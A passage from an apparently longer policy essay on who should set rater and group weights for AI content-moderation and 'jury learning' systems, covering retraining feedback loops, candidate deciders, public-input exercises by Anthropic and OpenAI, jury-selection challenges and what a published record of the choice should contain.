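where f(t) is the current model's prediction, f* is the part of people's judgment that doesn't depend on the model, and α and β are the strengths of the two influences. If β is between 0 and 1, repeated retraining converges to α/(1 − β) times f*, wherever it started. If β is 1 or more, the predictions grow without limit unless the developer adds a large enough penalty on large predictions.

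Let f be how many percentage points the predicted share of "harmful" judgments is above 50. Suppose users left to themselves would say 60%, the current model predicts 40%, α is 0.3 and β is 0.7. Successive retraining gives

46%, 50.2%, 53.1%, …

and the predictions approach 60%. The comment comes down after the second retraining, even though the model influences the ratings more than the users' own opinions do. If users left to themselves would say 52%, it takes six rounds to pass 50%. A forum that retrained once a year would spend most of that time keeping up a comment that its users, left to themselves, would have removed.

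Hardt also shows how to measure the model's influence, β, without waiting. In the first example, the prediction rises by 6 points and then by 4.2, so β = 4.2/6 = 0.7. The forum can then work out that users would say 60% without that influence. This works only if users' own opinions stay fixed, because the ratio would otherwise reflect changes in those opinions too.

The result depends on people keeping some opinion of their own. If α is 0, there is no independent opinion left to recover, and if β is also 1, every new model copies the last one. The experiments with persuasive chatbots raise another problem, because a lasting change in someone's values could become part of f* itself. Hardt's model also doesn't cover a forum whose critics leave, where retraining would converge on the opinions of those who stayed.

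Even when retraining works perfectly, f* here is an average over everyone who rates. In the forum's case, a figure of 60% would not be influenced by the model, but 40% of the raters would still disagree with the majority.

A forum could run an experiment to measure how much of the shift its own system caused. It could randomly assign some new users to see comments without the model's filtering for a few months, then ask everyone, including those who had left, to rate the same comments. If the two groups gave similar ratings, the forum could be more confident that its users' latest judgments were their own. If the ratings differed, the forum would have to decide which group's ratings to train on.

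## Who should hold the choice

The examples so far have treated the forum as one person who picks the raters, weights and dates. In practice, the choice might fall to an engineer at the company that trained the model, a moderator, each user, the people insulted in comments, a panel of randomly selected citizens, or a legislature. They would probably choose differently, and the rest of us would have different reasons to accept each one's choice.

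### Six candidates and five tests

The table gives rough answers to five questions about each candidate. Can others hold it responsible for a bad choice? Does it bear the consequences? Does it understand how the choice affects the system's outputs? Does it have a conflict of interest? Can other people contest its decision?

| Candidate | Responsible? | Bears the consequences? | Understands the effect? | Conflict of interest? | Open to challenge? |
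|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Partly | Little | Knows the model, but not each community | Commercial | Rarely |
| Deployer | Yes | Partly | Often best | Commercial | If it publishes the choice |
| Individual user | For private use | Yes, but others may too | Partly | When outputs affect others | Seldom necessary for private use |
| Affected groups | Hard to arrange | Most of all | Know the harm, less so the side effects | Sometimes | Depends on who speaks for them |
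| Random public panel | Weakly | As members of the public | After a briefing | Little | If someone can reopen the decision |
| Legislature or regulator | Through elections and courts | Little | In general, but not case by case | Political | Yes, but slowly |

No candidate does well on every criterion, and it is particularly hard to find one that bears the consequences but has no interest in the result. A member of group C who reads insults every day would gain from weights that favour group C. That interest differs from a company's interest in advertising revenue, because protecting people from harm is part of what the weights are for. But a group may also want to silence its critics, so being affected by the choice doesn't make anyone impartial.

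### Developers and deployers

A developer usually knows better than anyone how its model responds to a change in group weights, and it can set limits that hold in every product built on the model. It knows much less about the communities that will use those products. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes software for scheduling school start times in Boston. The policymakers and developers tried to reduce racial disparities but overlooked other things that mattered to families. The community objected, and the city never adopted the software.

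Deployers are closer to the people affected. The forum's operators see users' complaints, know the forum's purpose, and can change a setting the same day. There is also a specific organisation to blame if the setting is bad. Gordon and colleagues hold that organisations are responsible for the decisions of the classifiers they deploy.

But a deployer that picks the raters is choosing who judges its own product. Lee and colleagues note that social media companies design their ranking algorithms to maximise profit and satisfy advertisers, often at the expense of values such as privacy. A forum that earns more when people stay longer could give more weight to raters who tolerate the arguments that keep people reading, and defend this as respect for free speech.

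A deployer can bring in outside opinions without giving up control. *Framework Meaningful Engagement 2.0* (2025), a guide from the European non-profit ECNL, reports a pilot with the chat platform Discord in 2023 and 2024. The pilot dealt with the models that Discord's safety team builds to flag and moderate abuse and harassment, with a focus on teenagers. Such consultation can correct a company's mistakes about what people want, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because the company still decides which advice to take.

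### Users and affected groups

The user is well placed, by nearly every test, to choose the tone of a private answer. The user is affected by the result, can see it at once and has no reason to choose badly. The case for letting the user choose is much weaker when the output reaches someone else, as with a message written to humiliate a colleague.

However, many users may never open the settings. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) acknowledges that a model's defaults are powerful even though the company offers personalisation.

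When an output isn't private, the people it harms have the best claim to a say, because of what they know and what they stand to lose. Companies also have less reason to listen to them than to paying customers. But it can be hard to find someone who can speak for them. In Lee and colleagues' study of a food charity, recipients of the donated food took no part, because the charity had no contact details for them and the researchers thought recipients knew too little about how the service worked. Staff at shelters and food pantries spoke for them instead. This was practical, but a pantry manager may care more about reliable deliveries than recipients do.

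Giving a group more weight may also be the wrong way to help it. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?* uses the assignment of students to schools to argue that collecting individual preferences can hinder distributive justice. For example, a family can rank the schools on a list, but it can't use the ranking to say that all of them need more money. Similarly, members of group C might rather have a better way to block abusive users than a larger share of the vote on each comment.

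### Public panels and legislatures

A randomly selected panel has no product to sell, and its organisers can't pick members for their opinions. Unlike simulated jurors, its members can also talk to each other. *Fair Juries* (Diamond and Hans, 2023) describes an experiment in which mock juries discussed a racially charged case. Half the juries were all White, and half had four White and two Black members. The mixed juries deliberated for longer and more accurately, and their White members made fewer factual mistakes than those on all-White juries. A forum could therefore have the panel discuss the weights, then use a simulated jury to apply them to thousands of comments.

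A panel is hard to hold responsible, because it disbands afterwards and nobody can vote its members out. Its selection may also be less random than it appears. Diamond and Hans explain that courts lose potential jurors through incomplete address lists, eligibility rules, exemptions and unanswered letters. Once the panel meets, some members may dominate. *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (2024) warns that voting can lead to bad outcomes when participants have very unequal power.

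Legislatures have authority over people who never agreed to a company's terms, and voters can replace their members. They can also force a company to publish its weights, which a panel can't do. However, laws are general and slow to change, so a legislature is poorly suited to deciding how much weight each of three groups' ratings of an insulting joke should get. Governments also have a conflict of interest when the comments are about the government. A law that chose the raters for political speech could be more dangerous than a company's bad choice, because users can leave a forum more easily than they can leave a country.

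### How a food charity set its weights

Few organisations have let outsiders choose group weights. Lee and colleagues did so with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that sends surplus food from shops and schools to organisations that feed people. Its staff chose where each donation went, and 20% of the recipient organisations received 70% of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm that would spread the food more evenly without making volunteers drive too far.

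The researchers worked with three employees, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors. Participants compared pairs of possible recipients, which differed in features such as distance, poverty rate and the time since the last donation. A model learned each person's priorities from these choices. Participants could also write their own scoring rules. Of the 15 who later chose between the two, ten preferred the model trained on their choices and five preferred their own rules. For each new donation, every participant's model ranked all the possible recipients, and the Borda count combined the rankings.

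The researchers also asked participants how much each group should count. All but one thought the weights should depend on people's roles. On average, they gave 46% of the weight to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Nearly everyone, including the donors, put donors last or joint last. The algorithm split each group's votes evenly among its members, so each employee had about 15 votes out of 100 and each person from a recipient organisation had three.

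In a test on records of 1,760 past donations, the algorithm gave the less-favoured half of the recipient organisations about 20% of the food, compared with about 5% under the staff's decisions. The median trip was also shorter, at 5.5 miles instead of 6.15. But the test used only one set of weights, so it can't show how much the weights mattered. All the groups wanted to favour poorer areas and shorter trips, and disagreed mainly about the balance between them, so equal weights might have produced similar results. The charity had not yet started using the algorithm.

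Participants chose the group weights, but the researchers decided which groups counted as stakeholders, limited the number of people from each, picked the features and chose the Borda count. Three participants said they had trouble thinking of an alternative to this method. Employees made the final choice from the system's top 12 options.

### Public input at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write rules for a chatbot. The project used Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model to follow a written list of principles called a constitution. As *C3AI* (2025) summarises the process, members of the public proposed guidelines and voted on them. The organisers selected guidelines based on the votes, grouped and rewrote them by hand, and trained a model on the result. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang,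 Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that four of the researchers turned the public's statements into a constitution.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) reports that the resulting model performed at least as well as one trained on Anthropic's own constitution. It also points out that the process is a kind of majority rule, since the principles most participants chose would govern everyone. The public decided what the model should do but didn't set any conditioning values. The organisers chose whom to ask and how to turn votes into principles, so a permanent minority would have had the same complaint as group C.

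OpenAI has asked for public input on its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies with around 1,000 people. For a larger exercise, published in August 2025, OpenAI recruited more than 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four responses to each, and explained the ranking. OpenAI chose the prompts and prepared the responses.

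A language model then ranked the same responses according to its reading of the Model Spec, and participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI turned some of these disagreements into proposed changes, and its internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest.

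The 80% figure is weaker support for the Model Spec than it seems. OpenAI notes that the ranking model was trained on human preference data, which may have affected how it interpreted the document. The average also hides disagreements among the participants, and OpenAI didn't check its final proposals with them.

OpenAI kept control of every conditioning value. It chose the participants, looked for preferences they shared, and applied the results to a single set of defaults. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, which has roughly 4% of the world's population, so if every participant counted equally, Americans had about eight times the weight they would have had in proportion to population. That weight may be closer to their share of OpenAI's users. OpenAI says later work could define several defaults for different perspectives. OpenAI would then have to decide which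 default each user gets.

In a follow-up by OpenAI, participants wrote criteria for a good response and rated each one, with positive numbers for things the model should do and negative numbers for things it should avoid. This lets people raise points that the company missed. But only the person who wrote a criterion rated it, so the ratings don't measure how many others would agree. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes such public feedback as a way to help keep humanity in control of how AI behaves, but feedback gives people only influence unless they can also overrule the company.

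| Procedure | Who chose the raters? | Who chose the group weights? | Who had the final say? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food charity (Lee and colleagues) | Researchers, from people who volunteered | Participants | The charity's staff |
| Public constitution (Huang and colleagues) | Organisers | Organisers, through the voting rule | Organisers |
| Model Spec survey (OpenAI) | OpenAI | OpenAI, through its analysis | OpenAI's internal reviewers |

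None of the three asked participants to choose a reference date. They all used the judgments that the organisers had just collected.

People can contribute to an AI system without controlling it. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) describes systems built from components that many people supply. The researchers say this gives contributors a legitimate claim on how the systems are used, but they assembled and ran the systems themselves and state that they did not implement collective governance. They suggest that future systems could weight contributors' votes by how much each person contributed. That would favour those with the most data and computing power, who seldom have the most at stake.

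*Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) gives participants more control, though over public budgets rather than AI. Citizens help set weights for different kinds of impact, and these weights determine how much the group's deliberation counts compared with individual votes. Each participant later gets a receipt showing how the system spent their share of a virtual budget. A forum could likewise let users set the weights and then show each of them which decisions their judgment affected.

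### When a platform blames its jury

Gordon and colleagues' system does not specify who operates it or under what rules. Someone has to decide which comments go to the jury, when a comment needs a different jury, and how much weight the verdict gets relative to a human moderator's opinion. The forum could keep the decisions it cares about most by having its staff handle comments about its advertisers and sending everything else to the jury. It could then tell critics, with partial truth, that a jury of users decides what stays up.

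The forum shares responsibility for the jury's verdict if it could have reversed that verdict by changing its own settings, such as the group weights.

Freedman warns of a related danger, that a system may get credit for being democratic while producing unrepresentative results. For example, in the demonstration with simulated jurors from three centuries, juries with equal numbers from each century answered a question about marriage. They most often chose the 16th-century juries' favourite answer under plurality and instant-runoff voting, but the 20th-century juries' favourite under the Borda and Copeland rules. Every juror had a vote in both cases, so an operator could call either result democratic. Yet the 21st-century juries, the only ones that represent people alive today, favoured neither answer.

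We need to know which settings a company controlled to tell whether it is avoiding blame. To tell whether a result is representative, we need to compare the jury with the people affected and check whether another reasonable jury or voting rule would have changed it.

### Objections to who is on the jury

Gordon and colleagues suggest that once an organisation has published its jury's composition, people could object to it much as US lawyers can make a Batson challenge. In American trials, each side can usually remove a few potential jurors without giving a reason. In *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors may not do this because of a juror's race. Later cases extended the rule to defence lawyers, civil trials and gender.

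A Batson challenge has three steps. The lawyer who objects must first point to something that suggests discrimination. The other side must then give a reason for removing the juror that has nothing to do with race. Finally, the judge decides whether to believe that reason.

Diamond and Hans argue that this procedure has not kept race out of jury selection, partly because neutral reasons are easy to find. In an experiment, practising lawyers played the prosecutor in a case with a Black defendant and removed one of two potential jurors, either a journalist who had written about police misconduct or an executive who doubted forensic evidence. When photographs showed the journalist as Black and the executive as White, 79% of the lawyers removed the journalist. When the photographs were swapped, 43% did. The lawyers rarely mentioned race and instead gave other reasons from the jurors' backgrounds.

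The same thing happened in the trial of three White men accused of killing Ahmaud Arbery, a Black man who had been out jogging, in a Georgia county that is about 27% Black. Defence lawyers removed eight of the nine Black potential jurors they could, leaving a jury of 11 White people and one Black person. The judge said there appeared to be intentional discrimination but accepted the lawyers' race-neutral reasons.

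Several states have since changed the rules. California, Connecticut and Washington no longer require proof that the discrimination was deliberate, and they treat some common reasons for removing a juror as suspect, such as distrust of the police or living in a high-crime area. California and Connecticut also require a reason as soon as someone objects. In Washington, the judge must block a removal if an objective observer could view race or ethnicity as a factor. Diamond and Hans say it is too soon to know whether these reforms will change outcomes.

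A forum would need to adapt the procedure, because jury learning openly assigns seats by group. A deployer that reserves six seats for women can't give a reason unrelated to gender and shouldn't have to. It should explain why that allocation suits the task and whether it would apply the same reasoning to other groups.

Neutral-sounding rules deserve more suspicion. Suppose the forum drops raters who often disagree with the majority, on the grounds that they are careless. It tests raters on ten comments like the original one and keeps those who match the majority on at least five. On each comment, 35% of group A, 60% of group B and 90% of group C would answer "harmful", but a narrow majority overall would not. If every answer is independent, about 90% of group A's raters pass, compared with 37% of group B's and fewer than one in 500 of group C's. Although the rule doesn't refer to groups,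 it removes almost everyone in group C and lowers the predicted share who would call the original comment harmful from 0.48 to 0.39. Under Washington's standard, an objector would not have to prove that the forum intended this.

Unlike a court, the forum can find out how a different jury would have decided, because its juries are simulated. It can put the missing raters back and run the same comments again, so an objector could show how many verdicts the exclusion changed.

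Unlike a court, the forum also lacks a judge who works for neither side. If its own moderators rule on objections, they will probably accept their colleagues' reasons. The proposal therefore needs someone outside the company who can see the raters' data and order a change.

### Who chooses the choosers

If a public panel sets the weights, someone has to choose the panel, and someone has to choose that person. This regress objection, familiar from Gabriel's doubts about voting, also applies to the food charity study. Participants chose the group weights, but the researchers averaged their proposals, giving each participant an equal say, without a vote on whether that was fair.

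The objection is correct that no procedure can fully justify itself. But it applies to every candidate, including an engineer who sets the weights alone, so it gives no reason to prefer the engineer to the panel.

Who holds the choice also matters only when different choosers would produce different outputs. If group B keeps its 30%, the original comment comes down whenever group C's weight is above 13.6%. Suppose a random panel, a meeting of moderators and a vote of all users propose weights of 15%, 18% and 25% for group C. The comment comes down under all three, so the forum doesn't have to decide who had the best right to choose for this comment.

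Repeated averaging can sometimes stop the regress. Suppose a forum has two groups of users and asks each to divide the weight. The larger group proposes 70% for itself and 30% for the smaller one. The smaller group proposes 40% for the larger group and 60% for itself. If the larger group's current say over the weights is m, combining the proposals gives it a new weight of

0.7 × m + 0.4 × (1 − m)

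If the groups start with equal say, the larger group's share rises to 55%, then 56.5%, and eventually about 57%. If the larger group starts with all the say, its share falls to 70%, then 61%, and eventually about 57% again. The starting shares don't affect the final ones, so nobody has to decide who should have chosen first.

This works well for people like the charity's donors, who gave their own group little weight, but badly for selfish people. If the smaller group demands 100% for itself, the 0.4 in the formula becomes 0, and the larger group loses 30% of its remaining weight in every round until it has almost none. A cap on how much weight a group can give itself would prevent this, but someone would have to set the cap. The method also assumes that everyone agrees on what the groups are.

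The most practical reply is that a choice can become more legitimate after someone has made it. We accept courts partly because we can appeal their decisions, and legislatures partly because we can vote their members out, even though no earlier vote settled every rule they follow. A panel's weights would deserve more acceptance if people could see them, challenge them and get them changed. The first choice still matters, because a panel that excluded group C would start with a serious defect that an appeal might never fix.

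### Dividing the choice

Since no candidate passes every test, dividing the choice among several makes sense. *The Right to AI* (2025) suggests combining local autonomy with standard guidelines. A legislature could set limits, such as a ban on giving any group a weight of zero. A public panel could pick the default within those limits, and each community or user could adjust it within a smaller range.

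The size of that range determines who really decides. Suppose the panel sets the weights at 60/30/10 and lets local moderators move up to five percentage points between groups A and C. For comments on which A and C differ by 0.55, as they do on the original one, this can change the total by at most

0.05 × 0.55 = 0.0275

Local moderators can therefore reverse the default when the total is within 0.0275 of the threshold, which includes 0.48 but not 0.45. If most disputed comments fell inside that band, the panel would have given most of its power to the moderators, perhaps without realising it. The forum should count the disputed comments in that band before setting the range.

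OpenAI divides its rules into levels and says public input is less likely to change the higher ones. This caution is reasonable, because a survey about individual prompts can't show whether a rule would make mass manipulation easier. But it also means the public has the least influence over the rules that users can't adjust for themselves. A panel with time to hear from experts would suit those rules better than a survey.

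Dividing the choice also makes it easier to avoid blame. The moderators can blame the panel, the panel can blame the legislature, and the legislature can blame the company that advised it. Each setting therefore needs one named body that is accountable for it, and the deployer should be accountable for whether the system uses the settings that others chose.

*The Right to AI* warns that repeated consultation without visible results can cause participation fatigue, so a panel should spend its time on the few settings that change many outputs or harm people. The company can decide how formal its chatbot sounds, as Coyne suggests, and let users change it.

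### What a published record should contain

All these arrangements depend on whether people can find out what was chosen. Many public bodies already list their algorithms in registers, but these can leave out a lot. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), six participants used such a register to map how people control an algorithmic system called Avola. They added missing organisations and connections, and marked parts that the register alone didn't explain. Staff from civil society groups asked about complaints channels, among other things.

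A useful record for the forum might look like this, with invented figures:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Values | Weights of 60/30/10; ratings from the last two years; user shares from last month |
| Who chose them | A panel of 50 users; the head of moderation answers for their use |
| Reasons | Every user counts equally; the panel rejected equal weights for groups because the groups differ so much in size |
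| Effect of alternatives | Out of 10,000 recent comments, equal weights would reverse 420, and four more points for group C would reverse 90 |
| Objections | An outside reviewer replies within 30 days |
| Review | In one year, or sooner if any group's share of users changes by five points |

The effect of alternatives is probably the most useful entry in the record, because few people can say whether group C should have 10% or 14% of the weight, but many can look at the 90 comments that depend on it and say which decisions seem right. The record should include examples of these comments and show which groups they are about. An outside reviewer should pick the examples, because the forum could otherwise choose the least embarrassing ones. A public version of the system, which Gordon and colleagues also recommend, would let people test alternatives that the forum didn't think of.

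Individuals also need an explanation. Gordon and colleagues imagine an activist who wonders whether a platform removed a post because its raters had different political views. The forum could tell the activist how each group's raters would probably have judged the post and whether other weights would have saved it. The food charity's software similarly showed how each group ranked a recipient on average. The top 12 options often left out every group's first choice, so seven participants asked to see those choices too.

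A forum should limit what it publishes. If a group has only a few raters, details of their judgments could reveal who they are. Gordon and colleagues warn that attackers might recover private facts such as a rater's sexual orientation. For small groups, the forum could publish ranges and show the exact figures only to the outside reviewer.

Openness can also reduce trust. One volunteer at the food charity lost some confidence in the charity when she learned that its staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food, the factors that mattered most to her. She still thought the algorithm was fair, because everyone had helped to build it. She had also learned something true about the charity and could now argue with its staff about it, even if a company might see her reaction as a reason to publish less.

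The record should also specify what happens if nobody does the review. If the old weights stay in force, they become a default that no one has chosen, and the forum has little reason to reopen the question. If they expire, the forum needs a fallback, and whoever picks the fallback could gain by delaying the review. One solution is to keep the old weights for a short, fixed period and then let the outside reviewer call a new panel without the forum's consent.
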